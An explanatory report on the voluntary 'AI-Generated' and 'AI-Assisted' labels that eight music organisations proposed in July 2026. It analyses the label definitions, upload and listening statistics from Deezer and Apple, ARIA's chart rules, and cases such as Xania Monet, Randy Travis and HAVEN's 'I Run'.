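# The July 2026 voluntary labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted music

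## How recordings reach listeners, and what was announced on 10 July 2026

In July 2026, a coalition of eight music organisations proposed two labels for recorded music, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". The labels concern generative AI, which is software that produces new sound, text or images from a prompt or an example. Software that only edits or cleans up existing sound, for instance by removing hiss from an old tape, does not count. Streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer play recordings to the public, and the coalition wants them to show the labels beside individual tracks, much as they already mark explicit lyrics.

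Eight music groups announced the labels on 10 July. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) lists them: IFPI itself, which represents record companies worldwide; the RIAA, its American counterpart; A2IM, WIN and IMPALA, which speak for independent labels; the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys; the performers' union SAG-AFTRA; and the Human Artistry Campaign. AI-Generated is for a recording whose creative elements came wholly or primarily from generative AI, and AI-Assisted is for a substantially human recording in which generative AI made some expressive elements. Both labels are voluntary, and neither was available that day. IFPI promised them only for "the near future" and left the practical side to work with streaming services, distributors and standard-setting bodies. Only the short definitions and two suggested icons existed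 on 10 July. Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, describes the icons as a black tile with "AI" in white capitals and a white tile with "ai" in lower case.

None of the eight runs a streaming service, so whether listeners see the labels depends on companies that handle the recordings later in distribution.

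### From the artist to the screen

Suppose a singer makes a track at home. She sings, plays the guitar, and uses an AI music generator to add a string section. When she finishes, she may be the only person who knows that the strings are AI-generated.

The big streaming services generally do not take files from individual artists, so the singer needs a distributor, a company such as TuneCore or DistroKid that delivers recordings to them. She uploads the audio and fills in a form. Her answers become the track's metadata, which includes the title, the performers, the songwriters, whether the lyrics are explicit and, if the distributor asks, whether she used AI. The distributor puts the metadata into a shared format and sends it to each service with the audio. DDEX, the body that sets these formats for the industry, now has a standard for disclosing AI use, which Spotify said in September 2025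 it would support. If the singer has a contract with a record company, that company usually handles the paperwork, so the information passes through one more company.

The service then decides what to display. Participating distributors send Spotify AI credits, which can specify that AI contributed to the lyrics, voice or instrumental parts. According to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), these credits appear in the mobile app's song details, so listeners see them only if they open those details. The coalition's labels would instead appear on the track itself.

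A label that relies on the supplier's word can be no more accurate than the answer on that first form. Streaming companies know this. Graham Davies, who heads the Digital Media Association, which represents Spotify, Apple and others, responded to the proposal by saying that such information "flows best when it travels the entire path from creator to fan", according to Music Business Worldwide. Oliver Schusser, the Apple vice president in charge of Apple Music, acknowledged in April 2026 that many record labels and distributors may not fully understand how much AI their catalogues contain, as reported in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

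Most new tracks come through the kind of distributor our singer used, or through an independent label. The three major record companies and their affiliated distributors delivered 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, down from 8% the year before, according to Luminate data in Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Independent and do-it-yourself distribution supplied the other 96.2%. These figures don't measure how often the tracks are played, but they do mean that a labelling scheme that worked only at the majors would reach less than 4% of new tracks.

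### The recording and the composition

A composition is a song's melody, harmony and lyrics. A sound recording is one fixed performance of the composition, and it is what a listener hears. The law treats them as separate works, and they often have separate owners, typically a songwriter or music publisher for the composition and a performer or record company for the recording. A band that covers an old song makes a new recording of an existing composition.

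Generative AI can now supply either. To make a whole recording, a user types a description, perhaps adds lyrics, and a service such as Suno or Udio returns finished audio with singing and accompaniment. A producer can also use AI for one part and leave the rest to people. A voice model can perform the lead vocal over instruments that a band played, or a generator can make the drums, the bass or our singer's strings.

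Some songs combine human and AI work. Xania Monet is an AI-made avatar whose songs have reached the Billboard charts. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, creates them by using Suno to turn her words into R&B compositions and performances, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The lyrics are human, while the software contributes to the rest of the composition and supplies the performance. An AI cover is a machine-made recording of an existing composition. The singer SZA complained in March 2026 of hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean.

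The coalition's labels apply only to the recording. IFPI left out lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art "at this point", so a song written by a chatbot but recorded by a band is not covered. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reported that Apple's own "Made With AI" label would also cover compositions, artwork and videos.

### How much new music is machine-made

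The coalition cited two figures from April 2026 in its announcement. Deezer had reported that fully AI-made tracks were 44% of the new music it received, and Apple Music had put its own share at more than a third.

Deezer, a French service, has the more detailed series because it has run its own detection software on incoming tracks since January 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* collects the daily counts up to April 2026. Deezer (2025) gives the 34% share for November, and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives the shares for the start of the series and for April. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

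| Date | Fully AI-made tracks a day | Share of deliveries | All other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

Total deliveries to Deezer grew by about 70,000 tracks a day over fifteen months, and AI-generated tracks account for nearly all of the increase. Deliveries of other music, in the last column, hardly changed, and AI-generated tracks now arrive in about the same numbers.

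In June 2026, AI tracks came to exceed half of all deliveries to Deezer, at least on the busiest days. The company was receiving about 90,000 of them a day, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published eleven days after the labels were announced. Deezer repeated both figures on 13 October in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), so either growth had paused over the summer or the company had not updated its figures.

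One of Deezer's totals is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The company reported detecting 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day, well above the highest daily rate it has announced. The larger total may include older files that Deezer scanned later. The daily figures are probably a reliable guide to the trend, but they come from one company, which also sells the detector.

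Apple's figure is a partial check on them. Schusser told Billboard in April that more than a third of what Apple Music receives is "100% AI", and that Apple has built its own technology to identify such tracks. Alston reported that Apple still put the share at more than a third in August. Distributors tend to send the same release to many services at once, so the two companies should see similar shares, and they roughly do.

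Both companies count only tracks that are entirely AI-made. Deezer does not typically tag tracks that mix generated parts with human work, so our singer's track with synthetic strings would not be in its count. The coalition's AI-Generated label is broader than Deezer's category, because a track with an AI lead vocal over human playing also qualifies. The upload figures therefore give something like a minimum for the number of tracks that would need the AI-Generated label, but they can't be used to estimate how many would need the AI-Assisted label.

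### Why so little of it gets heard

AI music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Schusser put it at below 0.5% of usage on Apple Music. (TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* quotes him on usage, but its summary says 0.5% of users.) Apple told the industry in an open letter that the share was "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. At Deezer the share is between 1% and 3% of streams, up from around 0.5% in November 2025, the figure given in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

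Even Deezer's figure overstates how much people listen to fully AI-made tracks, because up to 85% of those tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly played by bots. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to them makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of Deezer's streams. That is about the same as Apple's figure, though it is unclear whether Apple's excludes fraudulent plays.

AI tracks make up a third or a half of uploads but less than a hundredth of listening, partly because the two shares are measured against different totals. Uploads are counted against the month's new files, and listening against everything people play, including decades of older music. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) breaks down American audio streaming by the age of the track. Even in World Music, the genre where new releases do best, tracks up to 18 months old took only 34% of plays. AI tracks were perhaps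 30% of what Deezer received over the eighteen months to June 2026. If each had drawn as many plays as any other new track, they would have had at most about a tenth of all listening. This estimate is rough and mixes American data with a French company's, but it suggests that the age of what people play explains a good part of the gap, with much still unexplained.

Most uploaded tracks get few plays, whoever made them. Streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. Almost half of them got fewer than ten plays that year, and 88% got fewer than a thousand. Just 541,000 tracks, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for half of all listening, as Music Business Worldwide reported from Luminate's data. Plays are concentrated on a small number of recordings that already have an audience, a marketing budget or a place on a popular playlist. A generator makes it easy to add tracks but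 doesn't help them find listeners. Most of the AI tracks that reach Deezer are never streamed there.

Deezer instead attributes the low share to its own policy of keeping every track it detects out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. The policy must matter, since many people find new music through recommendations. But Deezer has a commercial interest in crediting it, and the share rose while the policy was already in force. AppleInsider argued that Apple's figure is low because listeners discover music through cultural relevance, an artist's identity and editorial promotion, and anonymous or mass-produced tracks have little of these. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, similarly argued that fans fall in love with artists and not only with songs.

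The AI acts that have succeeded fit this account fairly well. Xania Monet has a name, a visual persona, a human author with a story and, according to Billboard, a multimillion-dollar record deal. Breaking Rust, another AI project, has also reached the Billboard charts. People evidently will listen to machine-made recordings presented as the work of an artist, so the low share may have more to do with how people find music than with how these tracks sound, though the available figures are not enough to establish this.

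Luminate counted 2.8 trillion audio streams worldwide in the first half of 2026, so if Apple's ceiling of 0.5% held everywhere, AI tracks could have had up to 14 billion plays in those six months. Deezer looked at the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, and Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-made track. People who switch services may not be typical listeners. Still, the figure is consistent with AI music's tiny share of plays, because a single track in a library of several hundred puts a subscriber among the 57% but would make up very little of what they play.

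## What counts as AI-Generated

The coalition defines a recording as AI-Generated if generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". IFPI's examples are an AI-generated lead vocal performance, an AI-generated key instrumental performance, or entirely prompt-generated music. The word "or" joins the examples, so any one of them is enough. If a rock band replaced its singer with an AI vocal, the recording would be AI-Generated even if the band's members played every instrument and wrote the song.

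Other kinds of recording may also qualify, since IFPI introduces the three with "for example" and calls the definitions "high-level guidelines". IFPI does not define "creative elements", "primary portion" or "key".

The band's track would carry the same black tile with a white "AI" as a song made by typing one sentence. The AI-Assisted tile differs only in its colours and lower-case letters, so listeners will have to learn which design goes with which label.

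### Whether one AI part can be the "primary portion"

The lead-vocal example makes sense only if "primary" refers to importance. A lead vocal carries the words and usually the tune, and in most pop music it is the part people follow. In ordinary English, the primary portion of a thing is most of it, or at least the largest share, but by that measure the band's track would not count as AI-Generated, because AI supplied only one part in five. The definition of AI-Assisted also supports reading "primary" as importance. It requires humans to have performed the lead vocal, so the band's track would fit neither label if it were not AI-Generated.

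The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) also considers how important the AI-generated parts of a recording are. It announced in August that it would use the coalition's definitions to decide which recordings can enter its charts (ARIA, 2026). The Music Network quoted ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, as saying that "we need the key creative components to be human". She named lead vocals and lead instruments as key components.

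Judging a song by the role AI played in it has practical advantages. If the label depended on how many parts AI made, anyone could avoid it by recording a few real tambourines and shakers over a generated song. Judging by role also requires fewer facts. Josh Fawaz, from Queensland, reached fourth place on two ARIA charts in July 2026 with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". According to Information Age, he then confirmed that he had used AI and changed the track's Spotify description to say that the vocals and drums were AI-generated. Assuming that includes the lead vocal, the cover is AI-Generated, whoever or whatever played the keyboards. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University, warned in the same article that it might be "quite difficult" to show that a song has passed some threshold of AI input. This is a bigger problem for a threshold based on quantity than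 for one based on who sang.

The instrumental example is harder to defend. One key AI-generated performance is enough for the AI-Generated label, even if a human sings the lead vocal. Many people remember Gerry Rafferty's "Baker Street" mainly for its saxophone. If a generator had played that part, the recording would seem to be AI-Generated, even though Rafferty would still have sung every verse and other musicians would have played everything else. The saxophone is key to the record, but it is a stretch to call it the primary portion of the creative elements.

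Most cases will be less clear than "Baker Street". The strings our singer added to her voice and guitar are probably not key if they only fill out the chorus, but perhaps they are if they play the tune between the verses. She would have to decide this herself when she fills in the distributor's form, and two honest people could easily answer differently.

IFPI made matters worse by describing the labels, in the same announcement, as a way to tell "wholly AI recordings" from those where human artists used AI "in limited ways". The band with the AI singer belongs in neither group. Music Business Worldwide also summarised the proposal as a line between fully AI-generated and partly AI-made tracks, just before giving the examples that contradict this. If the trade press takes the black tile to mean "all AI", listeners probably will too, and they will wrongly assume that the band's four musicians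 didn't play on the record. A third label for mixed recordings would fix this but make the system less simple. The heads of IFPI and the RIAA say they expect to offer "additional information" as the labels spread, which could include a third label.

Wrongly classifying a recording as AI-Generated can harm an artist beyond the label itself. ARIA bars AI-Generated recordings from its charts, starting with the chart dated 31 August 2026. It also excludes them from its awards and may withdraw their gold or platinum accreditations. IFPI (2026) announced on 30 July that it was applying similar principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and working to extend them to more than twenty national chart programmes. Those principles require a recording to be "substantially human made", which IFPI did not define. ARIA takes the phrase to mean that human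 creative input is "the primary driver of the work". It will assess each recording on its own facts, and expects this "to get harder before it gets easier".

### Xania Monet

The verdicts here on Xania Monet, Randy Travis and HAVEN come from applying the coalition's published wording to public accounts of how each recording was made. They are not rulings by the coalition.

Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, showed the CBS interviewer Gayle King how she puts her own lyrics into Suno and adds prompts such as "slow tempo", "deep female soulful vocals" and "heavy drums", according to Marist Circle's *AI is Attempting to Kill the Artistry of Music* (2025). One of Xania Monet's best-known songs, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", is about Jones losing her father when she was eight.

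A track that Suno makes from a human-written poem clearly counts as AI-Generated, because Suno supplies the lead vocal and the instruments, and either would be enough. Whether the track is also "entirely prompt-generated" depends on whether a poem counts as a prompt, but the label is the same either way. The human-written lyrics don't affect the label, because the labels don't cover lyrics.

Jones regards AI as a tool and rejects the suggestion that she took a shortcut. "I still had to put in the work," she told King, and MusicRadar describes her adding prompts until she is happy with the result. She may well work hard, but the definition depends on what the AI made, not how much effort it took. Similarly, a producer who asks a session singer for forty takes has worked hard but has not sung. For the same reason, ARIA does not reclassify a generated recording as assisted because a human mixed,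 mastered or edited it. The label does have a drawback for Jones, because her poems about her father would carry the same black tile as the tracks that fraudsters upload in bulk for bots to play.

### When a person sings and AI changes the voice

No human singer performed Xania Monet's vocals, but voice conversion starts with a person singing the part. A model then turns that recording into a new one in a different voice, keeping the words, the melody and, to varying degrees, the timing and expression. It isn't obvious whether AI has generated a vocal in this case or only altered one.

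The country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 and has aphasia, which limits his ability to speak. In 2024 he released "Where That Came From", his first new music in more than a decade. The singer James Dupré had recorded the song around 2011 with Travis's longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, but that version never came out, according to American Songwriter.

ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back* reports that, for the new vocal, Warner Music Nashville brought in developers in London, who built two models of Travis's voice, one from 12 of his isolated vocal tracks and the other from 42. The tracks dated from 1985 to 2013. Lehning fed Dupré's vocal into the models, which took about five minutes to analyse it. He said the first result was "probably 70, 75%" of what people now hear. Lehning and the engineer Casey Wood then picked the best of the two models' output,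 changed the speed of the vibrato, and slowed and relaxed some phrases. Warner Music Nashville says that Lehning and Travis spent months on the vocals.

There is a decent argument that this recording is AI-Generated, because a model produced the sound of the lead vocal and Travis did not sing it. If that makes the vocal AI-generated, months of human editing don't change the classification, at least under ARIA's approach. The AI's contribution was also substantial. Dupré's version had gone unreleased for more than a decade, and the AI supplied Travis's voice, which distinguished the new version.

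The opposing argument rests on the word "performance". The coalition's example is an AI-generated lead vocal *performance*, but Dupré gave a performance when he sang the words with a certain timing and emphasis, and the models worked from that. Lehning still had to relax the phrases to make them sound like Travis, which is some evidence that Dupré's delivery remained in the models' output. The AI-Assisted label requires humans to have performed the lead vocal, but it doesn't require the performer to be the artist named on the cover.

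ARIA counts a recording as AI-assisted where AI "materially changed a human performance", and gives the example of a translation made from that performance with a voice-to-voice tool. ARIA worked closely with IFPI on its chart rules, so its interpretation deserves some weight, but the rules determine only what can enter the Australian charts.

American copyright practice draws much the same line between changing a performance and making one. In an interview published by the Library of Congress (2025), the US Copyright Office called the Travis recording "a good example of AI assistive use". The Office distinguishes AI that enhances human expression from AI that is the source of the expressive choices. It also registered the work, as the National Law Review notes. Copyright officials draw this line to decide whether a human author made enough of the work to own it, which isn't quite what a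 listener wants to know.

SAG-AFTRA, one of the eight organisations behind the labels, draws finer distinctions in its *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* with record companies. A "Digital Voice Replica" is a clone of a particular artist's voice, used in place of a performance by that artist. Travis's vocal looks like one. A "Synthetic Voice" sounds like a person but isn't recognisable as anybody, and the definition excludes digital manipulation of a real artist's voice. The contract separately allows companies to keep using older tools such as Auto-Tune, including to change a voice's timbre. The contract covers consent and pay, so it doesn't determine which label a track should carry, but it distinguishes between cloned, invented and processed voices, which a scheme with only two labels can't do.

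"Where That Came From" therefore seems to fit AI-Assisted better, mainly because James Dupré sang the whole vocal before anyone used AI on it. A listener couldn't learn from either icon that he was the singer.

### "I Run"

There is little dispute about what went into the model for the Travis record, but this is much less clear for "I Run". HAVEN, a project of the British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, released the dance track in October 2025. Its lead vocal sounds like a woman singing. Townsend (2025) reports in *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* that TikTok videos using the track drew more than 1.95 billion views.

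Walker confirmed that he had used Suno to make his own voice sound like a woman's, Beck reports in *The music industry is getting used to AI*. The duo conceded "AI-assisted vocal processing" in a statement to Billboard but denied referencing the British singer Jorja Smith's voice, according to Complex. Walker also said he made the track itself in Pro Tools, ordinary studio software, according to Songfacts' *I Run*. If these accounts are complete, "I Run" resembles the Travis record because a man sang the lead and AI changed how he sounded. On ARIA's reading, the track would be AI-Assisted.

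The law firm CMS reports that HAVEN altered the vocals with prompts meant to emulate "soulful vocal samples". Singing sounds soulful largely because of slides, ornaments and notes sung slightly late. If Suno added those, it supplied a good part of the performance, and the case for the AI-Generated label is much stronger. The public accounts of the track don't settle whether it did, but comparing Walker's original take with Suno's output could.

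This problem will arise often under ARIA's approach, because it treats voice-to-instrument tools the same way as voice-to-voice ones. A producer could hum eight bars and get back a violin solo with bowing and vibrato that nobody performed. At some point, so little of the original performance is left that the humming is really a prompt. Neither the coalition nor ARIA has said how much of the human performance must remain.

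Smith's record label, FAMM, also believes that someone used her catalogue to train an AI that wrote the song's lyrics and topline (the sung melody), according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). Even if FAMM is right, this would not affect which AI label applies, since lyrics and melody belong to the composition.

The RIAA and IFPI, which lead the labelling proposal, were among those that sent takedown notices over "I Run", according to CMS. The notices concerned copyright infringement and the misrepresentation of another artist, so they don't indicate how either body would classify the vocal. Billboard judged the track to be AI-generated and kept it off its charts for that reason, according to Songfacts.

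HAVEN then released the song again with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, on lead vocals. Her version would therefore avoid the AI-Generated label unless a key instrument was AI-generated. ARIA treats such a remake as a new recording, which can enter the charts but does not inherit the earlier version's chart history.

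## What counts as AI-Assisted, and what gets no label

Replacing an AI singer with a human one, as HAVEN did, can take a recording out of the AI-Generated category, but it may still need a label. A remake that kept some AI-made backing vocals, for instance, would be AI-Assisted, and the coalition would want streaming services to show a label beside it, a white tile with a lower-case "ai".

IFPI sets three conditions for the AI-Assisted label. Humans must have created the recording "substantially", so that it "expresses human creativity". Generative AI must have supplied "some expressive elements". And humans must have performed "the lead vocal and primary instruments". A recording needs no label if AI made nothing expressive, and it is AI-Generated if humans did too little.

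### What "expressive" leaves out

IFPI doesn't define "expressive elements". The term most naturally means the parts of a recording that involve musical choices, such as how long to hold a note or how hard to hit a drum. Backing vocals easily qualify, because a model that generates them also determines the phrasing and tone of voice. ARIA treats AI backing vocals behind a human lead vocal as AI-assisted, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

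Mastering is the last adjustment of loudness and tone before release. An AI mastering service takes a finished mix and returns the same performances, usually louder and better balanced. Interspace Music's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026) reports that ARIA puts AI mastering in a separate category, "AI in production", along with AI reverb and stem separation (splitting a recording into its voices and instruments). This is a chart rule, but it suggests that AI mastering alone would not make a track AI-Assisted. The music platform Subvert doesn't require artists to disclose such tools because, according to its *Is AI-assisted production allowed*, they "don't originate creative content" and only adjust audio that a human made.

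An element has to be both expressive and generated to count. Pitch correction can be very expressive, but it's on Subvert's list of exempt tools. On "Believe" (1998), Cher's producers applied Auto-Tune so heavily that her voice jumps between notes, and many people remember the record for that effect. "Believe" would still need no label, because Auto-Tune altered notes Cher had sung and didn't generate any.

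Some generated sound isn't expressive. For example, an editor might cut a cough out of a live recording and use a model to generate half a second of room noise to fill the gap. Such cases are probably rare, and most of the tools that need no label are exempt because they aren't generative.

Artists could easily miss this distinction. RouteNote, a distributor, describes AI-assisted music on its blog as made primarily by people but using AI in "parts of the creative or production process". An artist who relied on that summary would declare AI mastering. The law firm Venable (2026) complains that the phrases "AI music" and "generative AI" both lump together stem separators, mastering assistants, lyric-brainstorming tools and clones of living singers' voices. The coalition's definitions separate these fairly well, since only the voice clone would lead to a label, but artists have to know that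 when they fill in the form.

### "Now and Then"

The Beatles' "Now and Then" would need no label, although it could hardly exist in its present form without machine learning. John Lennon recorded himself singing it at the piano, on a cassette at home in New York in the late 1970s. The other three Beatles tried to finish the song in 1995 but gave up, partly because they couldn't separate his voice cleanly from the piano. Peter Jackson's team later developed software to separate voices and instruments for the documentary *Get Back*, and used it to extract Lennon's vocal from the cassette. Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr recorded new parts around the vocal, kept some of George Harrison's guitar from 1995, and released the song in November 2023.

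The voice on "Now and Then" is Lennon's own, though some fans expected a synthetic one after McCartney mentioned AI in an interview. It was isolated with a separation model, which learns from examples what voices and instruments sound like, then estimates which part of a mixed recording belongs to each. SAG-AFTRA lists isolating tracks among the established uses of digital technology that its contract does not affect. The Recording Academy gave the song a Grammy in 2025, under rules that make only human creators eligible.

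The software that recovered Lennon's voice was very important, but it added no performance, whereas a model produced the sound of the lead vocal on the Randy Travis recording.

Restoration can go further than separation, because a generative model can fill in a missing part of a voice on a tape with a plausible guess. Repairing a few dull consonants is close to cleaning. But if the model generated a missing sung line, it would be adding expressive material, and because that line is part of the lead vocal, AI-Assisted might be too mild a label. IFPI's guidelines set no threshold for how much reconstruction is too much.

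### AI-made samples

A sample is a piece of recorded sound that a producer reuses in a new track. If the sample comes from an AI generator, the right label depends on what the sample contains and how the producer uses it.

A single AI-generated snare hit probably needs no label if the producer programs the beat herself, because she still decides when the drum plays and how hard. ARIA treats AI instrument patches, meaning ready-made sounds, as production when a person then plays them, and the snare seems no different.

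A two-bar trumpet phrase is different, because the notes and phrasing come from the generator. If the phrase sits low in the mix, the track is AI-Assisted. If it is the hook, like the Chi-Lites horn sample in Beyoncé's "Crazy in Love", the track is probably AI-Generated, for the same reason as "Baker Street" with an AI saxophone.

ARIA also counts AI drum machines as production, which is harder to justify. The exemption makes sense if the machine only supplies sounds, but a machine that also generates the beat contributes at least as much as AI backing vocals do, and the beat may well be the key part of a dance track.

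### Where AI-Assisted ends

The definitions of AI-Generated and AI-Assisted may overlap because they use different words. A recording is AI-Generated if AI made a "key" instrumental performance, and AI-Assisted only if humans played the "primary" instruments. The saxophone in "Baker Street" is key, but the primary instruments could be the guitars, keyboards and drums that play throughout. With an AI saxophone, the record would then fit both definitions. ARIA repeats both words in its copy of the definitions. Presumably the coalition would want the AI-Generated label to apply, since its examples are explicit, but using one word in both definitions would be simpler.

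The singer who added AI strings to her voice and guitar gets the white tile, provided the strings only fill out the chorus. Suppose she also uses AI to generate bass, drums, piano and backing vocals, none of them prominent. She still performed the lead vocal and the primary instrument, but AI made most of the parts, so it is no longer obvious that humans "substantially" created the recording. Judging each part by its importance doesn't settle the question. The number of AI parts must also matter at some point, but IFPI gives no figure.

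Electronic music raises a more basic problem, because often nobody performs the primary instrument. A techno producer may draw every note on a screen and let the computer play them. Music played without a musician at the keys isn't new. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* mentions the player pianos of the early 1900s. A techno track made without generative AI needs no label, however little anyone performed.

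If the producer adds a faint, AI-generated background texture, the definition of AI-Assisted, read literally, excludes her track because no human performed the primary instruments. The track isn't AI-Generated either, because AI made nothing important in it. A folk record with the same texture would get the white tile.

Counting programming as performing would solve this, and the coalition probably intends that. ARIA's wording supports both readings. According to Information Age, ARIA says it is excluding recordings "with no human performance at \[their\] centre", which could rule out a good deal of techno. But ARIA's Charts Code of Practice (2026) excludes titles that are "not substantially human created", and someone who draws every note has created something. Beatport, a download store popular with DJs, also avoids the word "performed". Its policy, which the plug-in maker Mastering The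 Mix quotes, permits AI-assisted tracks "as long as they are majority human-created". That rule can apply to techno, though it isn't clear how anyone would measure a majority.

### A chatbot's song, played by a band

The labels apply only to the recording, so a song written entirely by AI can still get no label. If a band gets the words, chords and melody from a chatbot, then sings and plays every part without generative AI, the track doesn't qualify even as AI-Assisted. An AI-made cover image and video wouldn't change that.

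Xania Monet's songs are close to the reverse, with human lyrics and an AI performance, and they get the black tile. Listeners can therefore learn something from the labels about who performed a song, but nothing about who wrote it. Steve Canfield, of the songwriting site Song Cage, objects to this in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). It is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's announcement, in which the Recording Academy's chief executive, Harvey Mason jr., says the initiative keeps "creativity, authorship, and artistic intent" at the centre of every song.

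The announcement gives no reason for the exclusion. Canfield's explanation is that software can find traces of AI performances in the audio, whereas no test can distinguish a chatbot's verse from a person's. This is a weak reason because the labels depend on what the supplier declares, not on detection, and a singer can declare AI lyrics as easily as AI strings. Apple had already introduced a tag for AI composition in March. Another possible reason is that the coalition consists mainly of organisations for record companies and performers, not songwriters and publishers.

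ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters in the United States and Canada, do restrict AI songwriting. They accept songs that AI partly wrote but have told writers not to register songs made entirely by AI, as Canfield notes. The band could therefore release its chatbot song without a label but shouldn't register it with any of the three.

The charts' rules on songwriting are less clear. Interspace Music and Bandwagon's *Australia bans AI-generated songs from its official music charts* both report that ARIA requires human songwriting, but ARIA's published definitions don't mention it. In January, before the labels existed, IFPI Sweden barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart, saying it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters, producers and creators had made it through a "human-driven creative process". Under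 the coalition's definitions, the songwriters' work would not affect the label.

Composition is also hard to separate from recording when one program writes the notes and another plays them. A model can compose a bass line as a MIDI file, which lists which notes to play, when and how hard. An ordinary synthesiser then turns the file into sound. The notes are composition, which the labels don't cover, and the synthesiser isn't generative AI, so the track might need no label even though no human wrote or played the bass line. But the timing and force of each note are arguably part of the performance, which would make the bass line AI-generated. Electronic producers often work this way, and the published definitions don't settle the question.

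### What a missing label means

Listeners can't tell from a missing label whether a track contains no generative AI, uses AI that the labels don't cover (such as a chatbot's lyrics), or has AI in the recording that the supplier didn't declare. Suppliers may fail to declare it out of dishonesty, carelessness or confusion about the definitions.

The more AI-made tracks suppliers declare, the more likely it is that an unlabelled track is not AI-made. Suppose that 44 of 100 new tracks are entirely AI-made, Deezer's share for April 2026, and, for simplicity, that none of the others needs a label. If suppliers declare half of the AI-made tracks, the other 22 are among 78 unlabelled tracks, or 28%. If they declare 90%, the figure falls to about 7%. Tracks that people actually play would be much less likely to be AI-made, because few people listen to AI-made uploads.

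A "human-made" label would separate tracks whose makers say they used no AI from tracks whose makers said nothing. Distributors can ask makers about this. ONErpm's *Artificial Intelligence in Music* describes an upload form whose first option is "Human Created, No AI". That option allows standard virtual instruments, but it covers lyrics, melody and composition, so the band whose song a chatbot wrote couldn't choose it.

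The coalition's announcement doesn't explain why there is no label for human-made music, but there are practical reasons to omit one. Like the marker for explicit lyrics, the AI labels identify exceptions, whereas a human-made label would belong on most of the recordings ever released, including decades of music whose suppliers were never asked about AI. It would also give people a new reason to lie, since a false declaration would get them a badge instead of just leaving the music unlabeled. Still, Helen Smith of IMPALA hopes the scheme will lead to a provenance system that the industry can treat as "a quality mark", which sounds closer to a human-made label than to a warning. A simpler step would be to record "no AI" separately from an unanswered question in the metadata, even if listeners saw neither.

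In Australia, ARIA could exclude a title for lacking a label, because its code also bars titles that break "any industry or legally required AI labelling standards". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a voluntary scheme.

The table applies the coalition's definitions to nine productions, using ARIA's examples where the definitions are vague.

| Production | Label | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
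| Human voice and guitar, with AI strings filling out the chorus | AI-Assisted | The strings are expressive but not key |
| Human lead vocal and band, with AI backing vocals | AI-Assisted | Humans performed the main parts |
| Human recording with AI mastering and pitch correction | None | The tools only adjust existing sound |
| "Now and Then" | None | Software isolated Lennon's voice and did not generate it |
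| Human singer over an AI-made horn hook | Probably AI-Generated | The hook is a key instrumental performance |
| Human-programmed techno with a faint AI texture | Probably AI-Assisted | Programming has to count as performing |
| Chatbot's song, sung and played by a band | None | The labels don't cover lyrics or composition |
| Human recording with AI cover art and an AI video | None | The labels don't cover artwork or video |
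| Human poem that Suno sets to music and sings | AI-Generated | AI performed the lead vocal |

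## Who backs the labels, and what each wants from them

Five of the eight organisations behind these definitions represent record companies. IFPI represents more than 8,000 of them worldwide, and the RIAA represents several hundred in the United States, including the three majors (Universal, Sony and Warner). A2IM, WIN and IMPALA represent the independents. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, many of them actors and broadcasters. The Recording Academy is a professional body for people who make music, and the Human Artistry Campaign is an alliance of more than 180 organisations from the arts and journalism.

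All eight backers say in some form that listeners deserve to know when a recording contains generative AI. Several also want things that a label alone can't provide.

### What they say they want

Vikki Oakley of IFPI and Mitch Glazier of the RIAA said in a joint statement that they back the labels because human artistry matters to music lovers, so fans want to know whether and how a recording uses AI. IFPI also says the labels support compliance with "evolving requirements across jurisdictions". Companies that sell the same recording in dozens of countries therefore have a practical reason to want one set of definitions.

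In June 2024 the RIAA coordinated the major record companies' lawsuits against Suno and Udio for copying recordings to train their models. The AI labels don't help with that complaint, because a listener who sees the black tile learns that AI made the track but not whether the AI company paid for the music it trained on.

The independents talk mostly about trust. Ian Harrison of A2IM says the bond between artists and fans depends on "people knowing what's real". Noemí Planas of WIN links the labels to its earlier Principles for Generative AI, which she describes as human-centred and safety-first.

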